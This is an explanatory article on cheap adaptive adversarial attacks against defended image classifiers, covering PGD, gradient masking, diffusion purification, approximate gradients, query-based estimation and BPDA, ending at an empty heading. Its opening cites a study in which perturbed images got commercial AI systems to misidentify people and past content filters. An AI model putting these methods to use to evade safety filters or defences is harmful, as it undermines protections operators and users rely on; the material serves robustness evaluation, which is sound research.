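# Cheap adaptive attacks on defended models: approximate gradients and combined attacks in robustness evaluation

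## What makes a defended model expensive to attack?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically the input is a photograph, the alteration is too faint for a person to notice, and a classifier that recognised the original misclassifies the altered copy. Researchers have known about the effect in neural networks for more than a decade and have no general cure. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used a standard attack on publicly available vision models to perturb images, then showed the images to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In tests that tried to make systems misidentify people or to get past content filters, the attack succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six systems.

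A defended model is a classifier together with the mechanism meant to protect it. Some defences retrain the classifier on adversarial examples, while others leave it unchanged and put a cleaning stage in front of it. Evaluators test the protection by attacking the whole system at once. When the cleaning stage is long or random, that attack can need more memory than a graphics processor (GPU) has, or days of computing. Evaluators then use substitutes that need less memory or time, and their verdict on the defence depends partly on how good those substitutes are.

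### What the attacker knows and may change

Most of this research assumes a white-box attacker, who has the model's architecture, its weights and a full description of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that if the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the particular values the defence will draw. An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defence using all this knowledge.

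The attacker also works under a distance limit, since without one the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. CIFAR-10, the most common test bed, has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, each stored as 3,072 numbers. The usual limit lets the attacker change each number by at most 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. This is an $\ell_\infty$ limit, which caps the largest change to any single number. An $\ell_2$ limit instead caps the overall length of the change, commonly at 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, evaluators often use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255.

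Within the limit, the attacker looks for the image that the model handles worst. "Worst" needs a number, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class $y$. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which became the benchmark through Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For the $\ell_\infty$ limit its update is

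$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_{B}\big(x_i + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $B$ is the set of images within the limit around the original, and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} L$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the 3,072 numbers rises. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi_B$ then clips any number that has moved beyond the limit.

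If a colour value starts at level 100, the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. With a random starting point of 103, a step size of two levels and a gradient that stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. Each step also updates the other 3,071 values, and the attack takes perhaps 100 steps, computing a new gradient for each.

Evaluators report the result as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The figure is easy to misread. To call an input truly robust, one would have to know that every image in $B$ gets the right label. Even if the attacker could only use whole brightness levels, each value could take 17 settings, which gives around $17^{3072}$ images, far too many to check. An attack examines a few hundred of them. If it finds a misclassified image, the input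 is certainly not robust. If it finds none, the input may be robust or the attack may have been weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. (For a defence that uses randomness even this needs care, because such a defence can also get an input wrong by an unlucky draw.)

Madry and colleagues had some evidence that the bound need not be loose. When they restarted PGD from different random points, it often ended at solutions of comparable quality, as one would expect if the search were finding most of what there is to find. But those searches had a usable gradient, and a defence can make the gradient unusable without removing the adversarial examples.

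### How adaptive attacks became the standard

Some defences make their gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. This problem, called gradient masking, was common enough to change how the field evaluates defences. Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for cases where the defence's design makes masking inevitable. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients.

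"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. The defence may include an operation that has no derivative or is numerically unstable, so the gradient is missing or wrong. It may transform the input at random, so the gradient from a single run is misleading. Or it may pass an image through a neural network repeatedly, which acts like one extremely deep network, where gradients tend to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

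"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" broke six of seven defences completely and the seventh in part, using attacks suited to each. With the defences tested on their own, accuracy under attack was between 0% and 9% for the six and 55% for the seventh. The paper found no obfuscated gradients in adversarial training, which teaches the classifier on PGD examples and held 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of about 8/255. So not every defence was worthless, but PGD run directly against a defence, using whatever gradient it supplied, could greatly overstate its robustness.

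Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences whose designers had tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from three top conferences, reducing accuracy well below what the original papers had claimed.

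"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" broke thirteen defences using existing techniques. It found that designers had often tested a new defence by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces a network's activation function with one that keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input changes which values are kept, so the output jumps and the local gradient carries almost no information about where the loss is high. An attack that does not allow for this will make the defence look more robust than it is.

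Tramèr and colleagues conclude that an attack should go through the whole defence, or something close to it, including any stage that processes the input before classification. This directly affects how much work an attack takes. They also conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so evaluators cannot save effort by using one standard tool for every defence.

### The gradient through a defence

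Write the classifier as $f$ and the cleaning stage as $g$. The defended model is then $f(g(x))$: it cleans the image $x$ and classifies the result $z = g(x)$. The chain rule gives the gradient that PGD needs:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The right-hand factor is the ordinary gradient of the classifier at the cleaned image, which takes no more computation than it would without a defence. The left-hand factor comes from $J_g$, the Jacobian of the cleaning stage, a table of how much each number in the cleaned image changes when each number in the input changes. It converts the direction in which changing the cleaned image would make the classifier do worse into a direction in which to change the input. The product is the full gradient through the defence and the classifier.

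Machine-learning software computes the product by backpropagation, without writing out the table. It runs the calculation forward, then works back from the loss one operation at a time, multiplying by each local derivative. The extra work depends on how much computation $g$ requires, and it hardly matters for a light defence such as a small smoothing filter.

### How diffusion purification works

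Purification defends a model by cleaning its input with a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like. Among the versions in common use, the one whose $g$ requires the most computation relies on diffusion models, which many image generators also use. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version as DiffPure.

DiffPure first adds random noise to the input. In the discrete form of the process, with $K$ noise levels, this takes a single operation:

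$$x_K = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_K}\; x + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_K}\; \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_K$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image survives. The idea is to drown the attacker's small, carefully arranged changes in larger random ones. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and adversarial images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise grows.

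The classifier could not do much with an image in that state, so the diffusion model now removes the noise a little at a time. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, write the step from noise level $t$ to level $t-1$ as

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

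At each step, a large neural network, $\epsilon_\theta$, estimates the noise in the image. The step subtracts a fraction of this estimate, rescales the result, and adds a small amount of new noise, $\sigma_t z$. The constants $\alpha_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from a fixed schedule. After $K$ steps, the result is the purified image, $x_0$, which goes to the classifier.

The defence must add enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, but not so much that it also erases the dog in the picture, since the model may then restore some other animal. Nie and colleagues measure the noise by a time $t^*$ between 0 and 1. On clean CIFAR-10 images, one of their classifiers scored 91.03% at $t^* = 0.075$ and 89.02% at $t^* = 0.1$. They used the larger value against attacks with the 8/255 limit. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, give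 the step size as 0.001, so cleaning one small image at $t^* = 0.1$ takes 100 denoising steps, each a full run of the network. They also describe a related defence, GDMP, that noises and denoises the image four times, with 36 denoising steps in each round and 144 in all.

### Why backpropagation runs out of memory

Applied to this process, the chain rule gives one factor per denoising step. If $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the full gradient for one random run is

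$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_K}\; J_K^{\top} J_{K-1}^{\top} \cdots J_1^{\top}\; \nabla_{x_0} L(f(x_0), y)$$

The noising stage contributes only the constant in front. Each denoising step contributes much more, as differentiating its formula shows:

$$J_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(I - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

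The fresh noise $z$ drops out because it does not depend on the image. The remaining expression contains the derivative of the entire denoising network, evaluated at the exact image $x_t$ that the network received on that step.

Backpropagating through all $K$ denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Every layer of the network applies a nonlinear function, whose slope depends on where it is measured, so the backward pass needs the values that each layer held on the forward pass. It uses them in reverse order, starting with the last denoising step, so the values from the first step must stay in memory until all the later steps have been processed. At the end of the forward pass, memory therefore holds the inner values of all $K$ steps at once.

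Purifying an image takes less memory than computing the exact gradient through every purification step. The defender can discard each step's values as soon as the next image exists, so 100 steps take no more memory than one. When an attacker computes the gradient, nearly all the memory holds the network's intermediate values. The images take up little space, since a CIFAR-10 image at standard precision is about 12 kilobytes and a hundred of them are little more than a megabyte. Gradient checkpointing therefore saves memory by discarding the intermediate values and recomputing them later, which still gives the exact gradient but takes more time.

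Nie and colleagues report that memory use grows as $O(N)$, in proportion to $N$, the number of times the process calls the network. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attacks a purifier to create perturbations meant to survive purification and protect photographs from misuse by image generators. The diffusion model took 2 GB of memory and worked on images of 256 by 256 pixels, but backpropagation through just five denoising steps needed up to 25 GB.

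Excluding the model itself, that is roughly 4.6 GB per step. At the same rate, a hundred steps would need some 460 GB, while an H800, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, has 80 GB. The extrapolation is crude, and a purifier for CIFAR-10 needs far less memory because the images have 64 times fewer pixels. Even so, it runs out of memory if the process is long enough. Du and colleagues measured the memory needed for a single CIFAR-10 image on a GPU with 16 GB. Their purifier was an energy-based model rather than a diffusion model. It scores how natural an image looks and improves the score in many small, noisy steps. Memory use rose linearly with the number of steps and exceeded the GPU's capacity beyond 150 steps, whereas the defence's designers run it for 1,500.

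Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), who propose an improved purifier in *ADBM*, write that memory makes the full gradient through DiffPure challenging to compute. This seems more accurate than Lee and Kim's description of backpropagation through the full process as impossible. The gradient has an exact formula, but computing it the ordinary way takes more memory than evaluators had. For years they used approximate gradients or avoided gradients altogether. Some used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which differentiates a simple stand-in for the defence, and Lee and Kim used a surrogate process, a purifier with fewer denoising steps. Nie and colleagues complain that earlier purification defences had been tested only against these weaker kinds of attack, which made it hard to compare them with adversarial training.

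### Why time is short as well

The attack would be slow even with more memory, because PGD needs a new gradient at every step. When the defence is random, a single gradient is unreliable because the purifier draws different noise on each run. Attackers therefore average gradients over several runs, a technique known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

Attacking a defended model can take far more compute because the attack's steps, the random runs averaged at each step and the defence's own steps multiply. AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, has a version for randomised defences that by default runs two attacks of 100 steps each and averages 20 random runs at every step. That makes $2 \times 100 \times 20 = 4{,}000$ forward and backward passes for a single input. If the defence is a purifier with 100 denoising steps, each pass runs the denoising network 100 times in each direction,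 so one small image can take 400,000 forward runs and as many backward. By comparison, PGD with 100 steps on the classifier alone takes 100 passes through one network.

To save compute, evaluators usually start by reducing the number of test images. Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's clean accuracy on the whole test set, but measured its robust accuracy on a random sample of 512 images because adaptive attacks take so much compute. They checked that most of the rival defences scored about the same on the sample as on the full set. Even so, a robust accuracy near 70%, as they reported for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, has a standard error of about two percentage points on 512 images, so the sample can show large differences between defences but makes small ones hard to judge.

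Larger models force evaluators to scale back their attacks further. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers in front of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Adding the purifier DiffPure to InstructBLIP, which is built around a seven-billion-parameter language model, made each answer about 50 times slower. The paper puts the running time of the full randomised AutoAttack on that combination at 25 hours on an H800 GPU and 38 hours on the older A800, but doesn't state how many images that covers.

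They shortened the attack for their adaptive tests, using 20 steps instead of 100 and averaging 10 random runs instead of 20. This took 400 passes per input, a tenth of the default. The saving is understandable, and for some defences the shorter attack may find nearly everything the longer one would. But the resulting score can't show whether a defence withstood the attack or was merely too slow to attack properly.

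## How accurate must a gradient be for an attack to work?

An attacker who cannot compute the full gradient may still succeed with an approximate one. PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ limit uses only the gradient's signs, so an estimate can be badly wrong about the sizes of the components and still produce the same step as the true gradient. Wrong signs reduce the gain by an amount that is easy to calculate.

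### What a partly wrong step gains

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ the attacker's estimate. Call a PGD step that follows the signs of $\hat g$ a sign step. If its size $a$ is small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L \approx a \sum_i g_i \operatorname{sign}(\hat g_i) = a\,\|g\|_1\,(1 - 2w)$$

Here $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $g$, and $w$ is the share of that sum from entries where $\hat g$ has the wrong sign. An entry with the right sign adds $a|g_i|$ to the loss, and one with the wrong sign subtracts the same amount. The factor of two appears because each wrong sign leaves the loss $2a|g_i|$ lower than the right sign would.

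Suppose $g = (4, 3, 2, 1)$ and an estimate gets only the third sign wrong. The wrong entry accounts for 2 of the total size of 10, so $w = 0.2$ and the step gains $6a$ instead of $10a$, or 60% of the full gain. A mistake on the first entry instead would leave 20%, and one on the last would leave 80%. Choosing the signs by coin flip puts $w$ near one half, where the step gains nothing on average.

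*signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses the same calculation to study neural network training, where sign steps go down the loss instead of up.

Under an $\ell_2$ limit the attacker normally steps a distance $a$ along the estimate itself, so sizes matter too. The gain is then $a\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients and

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g \cdot \hat g}{\|g\|_2\,\|\hat g\|_2}$$

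If the estimate is $(4, 3, -2, 1)$, the cosine is 22/30 and 73% of the gain remains. The two measures can also disagree. An estimate of $(4, 3, -0.1, -0.1)$ has a cosine of 0.90 with the true gradient, but a sign step gives its two small, wrong-signed entries the same size as the others and keeps only 40% of the gain. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that an estimate suits an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

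### How many correct signs attacks have needed

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate a gradient must be to attack an ImageNet classifier. They took a single sign step of size 0.05, setting a chosen percentage of the gradient's signs correctly and picking the rest at random. With 20% set correctly, the classifier got more than 60% of 1,000 images wrong.

About 60% of all signs in the estimate were correct, not just 20%, because half of the random signs were right by chance. In the formula, $w$ is about 0.4, so the step keeps only about a fifth of the full gain.

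The largest entries matter most, as the formula implies. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) as well as ImageNet. On all three datasets, setting the signs of the largest 30% of entries correctly was enough to make the classifier misclassify about 70% of the images it had originally got right.

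These classifiers had no defence, and the perturbation limits were large. A step of 0.05 is about three times the 4/255 limit common on ImageNet. If the loss were linear, a fifth of the increase in loss at 0.05 would equal the whole increase at 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels, which is often enough to fool an undefended classifier. An attack on a defended model may need most of the available increase to succeed. The experiments also used random errors and a single step, whereas PGD takes many steps and an approximation that takes little compute may repeat its errors.

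### Why repeated errors do more harm than random ones

Suppose the loss is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The attacker can raise or lower each colour value by up to eight brightness levels, one level per step, and the loss is highest when every value is at one of its two limits. At each step, the attacker's estimate of each gradient sign is correct with probability 0.6, independently of the other signs and of earlier steps.

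A value then drifts towards its correct limit at 0.2 levels per step and takes about 40 steps to reach it. Four steps in ten still move it the wrong way, so it hovers about two levels short of the limit on average, and the attack ends with about 75% of the greatest possible gain. With steps a tenth as large, the value hovers only 0.2 levels short and the attack gets 97.5% of that gain, but reaching the limit takes about 400 steps.

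If the errors are fixed, the third value in the four-entry example moves the wrong way at every step and stops at the wrong limit, so the attack ends with 60% of the possible gain however many steps it takes. On the first step, the estimate with fixed errors is much better than the noisy one, which keeps only 20% of the gain. The noisy estimate becomes the better one as the attack goes on, so comparing two approximations over a single step can rank them in the wrong order.

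An estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. A sign step tolerates many biases. For example, an estimate that is always half the true size does no harm. Safaryan and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods*, prove that sign steps converge, even with a biased estimate, if each sign is right with probability above one half. If $\rho_i$ is that probability for entry $i$, the expected first-order gain is $a\sum_i (2\rho_i - 1)|g_i|$.

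They also discuss a two-variable problem in which an unbiased gradient estimate fails. For one choice of constants, the random gradient at one point is either $(0.44, -0.36)$ or $(-0.36, 0.44)$ with equal probability. The true gradient is the average, $(0.04, 0.04)$, so every draw has one sign wrong. Sign steps move back and forth along a line and never reach the solution. Averaging many draws before taking the sign would fix this, but a majority vote among the signs would not.

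Voting helps when each sign is right more often than not. Bernstein and colleagues analyse it as a way for many computers to pool noisy gradients. With 25 independent votes, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each vote is right 60% of the time, but only about 15% of the time if each vote is right 40% of the time. In the second case, adding votes makes the step worse.

An approximation such as BPDA can make both kinds of error. Athalye and colleagues found that its slightly wrong gradients still produced adversarial examples given enough steps, often more than an attack with correct gradients needed. Extra steps help when the errors change as the attack alters the image, but not when the approximation gives the wrong sign for a colour value at every step.

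### Where curvature breaks the picture

Real losses bend, so the gradient at the start of a step may not describe the end of it. The analysis in *signSGD* includes a correction for this. Turned round for an attack that climbs the loss, it reads

$$\Delta L \ge a\,\|g\|_1(1-2w) - \frac{a^2}{2}\sum_i C_i$$

where $C_i$ bounds how strongly the loss curves along colour value $i$. The gain grows with the step size and the penalty with its square, so too large a step may lower the loss.

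Wrong signs also reduce the guaranteed gain more. Suppose that $\|g\|_1$ and the sum of the $C_i$ are both 10. With every sign right, the guaranteed gain is $10a - 5a^2$, which peaks at 5 when $a = 1$. With $w = 0.2$, it is $6a - 5a^2$, which peaks at 1.8 when $a = 0.6$. The attacker keeps 36% of the guaranteed gain rather than 60%, and must take smaller steps to get it.

Even an exact gradient can be a poor predictor of the effect of a large change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that can change only a few pixels but can give them any colour, which makes each change as large as it can be. It compares the gradient's predicted effect of adding a pixel to the attack with the actual effect on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 models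 and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

The gradient's sign was more reliable than its size. Setting each of a pixel's three colour values to one end of its range gives eight possible colours. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, following the gradient's signs gave the most damaging colour in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance. The margin also curved most along the pixels with the largest gradients. On two robust ImageNet models, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the largest gradients was predicted to reduce the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but the margin rose by 0.02 to 0.05.

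The attack proposed in that paper uses the gradient to suggest changes but keeps a change only if the loss improves. When it accepted every suggestion, it failed on between 9.1 and 29.2 percentage points more images. PGD also accepts every step, but its changes are far smaller under the usual limits, so the problem is milder. A defence that makes the loss curve sharply could make it worse again. Checking the loss is also harder when the defence is random, because the loss may improve in a single run by chance.

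Curvature also makes the true gradient turn as the attack changes the image. This can help the attacker, since a value with the wrong sign at one image may have the right sign a few steps later. How fast the gradient turns varies widely. Ilyas and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.9 between the gradients at successive steps of an attack on ImageNet images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measured the same quantity on two adversarially trained copies of a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for one copy and 0.198 for the other.

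The two networks were nevertheless about equally robust at the limit used for that measurement, with robust accuracies of 73% and 75%. Cosines between successive gradients show how well an old gradient could be reused at the next step. They don't measure the accuracy of an approximation, and in this experiment they did not predict well whether the attack would succeed.

### Estimating the gradient without a backward pass

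An attacker who lacks the memory for backpropagation can instead run the defended model forward on slightly different images and estimate the gradient from the changes in the loss. Each run, called a query, takes no more memory than ordinary use of the model.

The simplest method, finite differences, changes one colour value at a time by a small amount $\delta$ and divides the change in the loss by $\delta$. It takes one query per value plus one for the original image, which comes to 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 268,204 for the ImageNet classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked. For a purifier with 100 denoising steps, a single CIFAR-10 gradient would take 307,300 runs of the denoising network.

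Cheaper methods change all the values at once, in random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \delta u_j) - L(x - \delta u_j)}{2\delta}\, u_j$$

Each fraction measures the slope of the loss along one direction, and the sum gives more weight to directions where the loss changes quickly. Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw the directions from a Gaussian distribution, while simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) uses vectors of random +1 and −1 entries. Both take $2n$ queries, and the attacker chooses $n$.

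The estimates are very noisy. For an image with $d$ colour values and a loss close to linear, an estimate from $n$ random directions has a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ with the true gradient when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. On a CIFAR-10 image, 50 directions (100 queries) give a cosine of about 0.13. Such an estimate is useful only because its errors are mostly random, so they cancel over many steps if each step uses new directions.

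With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, NES averaged 1,735 queries per successful $\ell_\infty$ attack on the ImageNet classifier and failed on 22.2% of images. Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They then improved on it by using prior knowledge that successive gradients resemble each other, as do the gradients of neighbouring pixels. This cut the average to 1,117 queries and the failure rate to 4.6%.

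Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly estimate only the signs of the gradient's entries. Their algorithm, SignHunter, flips the signs of a block of entries, keeps the flip if the loss rises, and moves on to smaller blocks. On an undefended MNIST classifier, it needed 12 queries on average. The published version of the paper, *Sign Bits Are All You Need for Black-Box Attacks* (2020), gives an average of 579 queries for an ImageNet model.

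SignHunter also came close to PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. It reduced accuracy to 47.16% with up to 5,000 queries per image, while PGD reduced it to 45.71% with 200 gradient computations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which makes PGD's total equivalent to 600 forward passes.

Methods without a backward pass are most useful where the gradient is missing or useless. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to attack PixelDefend, an early purifier that repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more probable under a generative model. PixelDefend's designers thought it impractical to attack the whole process with gradients because the gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit, the strongest of the original attacks left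 accuracy at 75%, while SPSA reduced it to 10%. Athalye and colleagues had already reduced it to 9% using BPDA, so two very different approximations gave nearly the same result.

On an adversarially trained classifier, whose gradients were usable, SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues describe methods like SPSA as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradients, and they warn that a search with more computation might have found even more adversarial examples for PixelDefend.

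A diffusion purifier's randomness also changes the loss from run to run, and dividing by a small $\delta$ magnifies the change. An attacker with a private copy of the defence can reduce this effect by using the same random draws for both queries in a pair and new draws for the next pair.

### Starting from a substitute model's gradient

An attacker can often get a gradient with little effort from a related model, such as a network trained to imitate the target or the same classifier without its defence. The crudest way to use such a substitute is to attack it and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Training an imitation takes many queries, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that the attacker trains it only once, so the number of training queries per image falls as the number of images grows.

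A substitute model's gradient can be too inaccurate for an attack to work. Uesato and colleagues examined a denoising network that had won a competition for defences. With perturbations limited to 2/255, the defended model had 75% accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial images made for the undefended classifier, but PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced this to 0%. The undefended classifier's gradient was biased as a substitute for the defended model's, and taking more steps with it could not correct the bias.

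It is safer to treat the substitute's gradient as a first guess, or prior, and let queries to the real defence decide how far to trust it. Let $v$ be a unit vector along that gradient. Two queries, at $x + \delta v$ and $x - \delta v$, measure the slope of the real loss along $v$. The attacker then measures $n$ random directions at right angles to $v$ and to one another, and adds up all the directions, each weighted by its measured slope. If the cosine between $v$ and the true gradient is $c$, the combined estimate has an expected squared cosine of about

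$$c^2 + (1 - c^2)\,\frac{n}{d}$$

On a CIFAR-10 image, combining a substitute that has a cosine of only 0.3 with 50 random directions gives a cosine of about 0.32, using 102 queries. Random directions alone would need more than 600 queries to match that. If the substitute is useless, the measured slope along $v$ is close to zero, so $v$ gets almost no weight and the attacker has wasted two queries.

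## How can an attack avoid differentiating the whole defence?

Computing $J_g$, the Jacobian of the cleaning stage, takes nearly all the memory and time needed for a full gradient. Attackers have five common ways to replace $J_g$ with something easier to compute or to do without it. The table shows what each one needs for a single gradient through a purifier like DiffPure, with 100 denoising steps.

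| Method | Forward passes of the denoising network | Backward passes | Denoising steps held in memory | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the bare classifier | 0 | 0 | 0 | The perturbation survives cleaning |
| BPDA with the identity | 100 | 0 | 0 | Cleaning passes on small changes almost as they are |
| BPDA with a fitted stand-in | 100 | 0, plus the stand-in's | 0, plus the stand-in | The stand-in's slopes resemble the defence's |
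| Adjoint method | about 200 | about 100 | 1 | A numerical solver can retrace the denoising path |
| Surrogate process, 20 steps | 20 | 20 | 20 | A shorter purifier reacts to changes as the real one does |
| Full gradient | 100 | 100 | 100 | The GPU has enough memory |

The surrogate process comes last among the substitutes because it takes the most memory, but it isn't the slowest. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, 20 surrogate steps take as long as 60 forward passes, compared with 100 for BPDA and 400 for the adjoint method.

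### Attacking the classifier alone

The attack that takes the least compute runs PGD on the classifier without the defence, then tests the resulting image on the defended model, so the defence runs only once.

This transfer attack works if the perturbation survives the cleaning. Designers build purifiers to remove exactly this kind of perturbation, so the attack's failure is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that compresses each image by keeping only its largest frequency components. Its designers had shown that adversarial images made for the undefended classifier stopped working after compression. But every operation in the compression was differentiable, so an attack could compute gradients through it. That attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 needed on an undefended model.

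Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. Transfer attacks work better when the attacker can find a model that is nearly identical to the target but easier to attack. Tramèr and colleagues describe BPDA as one way to do this.

### Differentiating the identity instead

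BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and whose Jacobian is the identity matrix. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the image with the defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the original image. This takes no more memory than running the defence normally and backpropagating through the classifier. It also works when the defence has no derivative.

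The forward pass must use the real defence. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions was completely ineffective against PixelDefend. If the identity is used in both directions, the method attacks only the bare classifier. It computes the gradient at the uncleaned image, so the gradient never reflects what the defence did to the previous step.

Athalye and colleagues used the identity function against JPEG compression and reductions in the number of brightness levels. They also used it, averaging over random runs, against two transformations that rebuild an image, one from parts of itself and the other from patches of clean images. On ImageNet, their attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of these transformations and produced the attacker's chosen class every time.

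Their justification is that these defences return an image close to the one they received, so $g(x) \approx x$. For a defence that rounds values, the identity's derivative is more useful than the true one. The true derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow, but over several rounding steps the output rises as fast as the input.

However, the condition $g(x) \approx x$ only constrains the values of $g$, while PGD relies on its derivatives. A purifier could return an image very close to its input and still remove everything the attacker had added.

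### A good stand-in and two bad ones

Take an image with two neighbouring pixels, and suppose the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image is $u = (3, -1)$. BPDA uses this as its estimate whatever the defence does. A mild denoiser replaces each pixel with 80% of its own value plus 20% of its neighbour's. The full gradient is then

$$J_g^{\top} u = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

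Both signs match those of $u$, so BPDA gives the same sign step as the full gradient. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.97.

The identity approximation gets worse as the defence mixes pixels more strongly. If each pixel takes 40% of its neighbour's value, the full gradient is $(1.4, 0.6)$. BPDA gets the second sign wrong and achieves 40% of the possible gain.

At 50%, both pixels become their average and the full gradient is $(1, 1)$. BPDA still raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, so the average and the cleaned image stay the same. The classifier therefore returns the same gradient at the next step, and the attack repeats the move until it reaches the limit. An evaluator would count the image as robust, although raising both pixels would have increased the loss.

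A defence that rotates changes to an image can make BPDA lower the loss it is meant to raise. Suppose the defence leaves the original image alone but turns a small change of $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ into $(\delta_2, -\delta_1)$. If the full gradient is $(1, 3)$, a correct sign step of size $a$ raises the loss by $4a$, while BPDA's step lowers it by $2a$. Comparing the images before and after the defence wouldn't reveal the problem, because they remain close when the changes are small.

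A diffusion purifier is probably more like the strong mixer than the mild one. Its noise hides fine detail, and the network then replaces it with detail that suits a typical image, so some changes to the input hardly affect the output. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes BPDA with the identity in its list of adaptive attacks, and describes it as able to handle non-differentiable purifiers but ineffective against diffusion-based ones.

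### Fitted stand-ins and a warning from 2020

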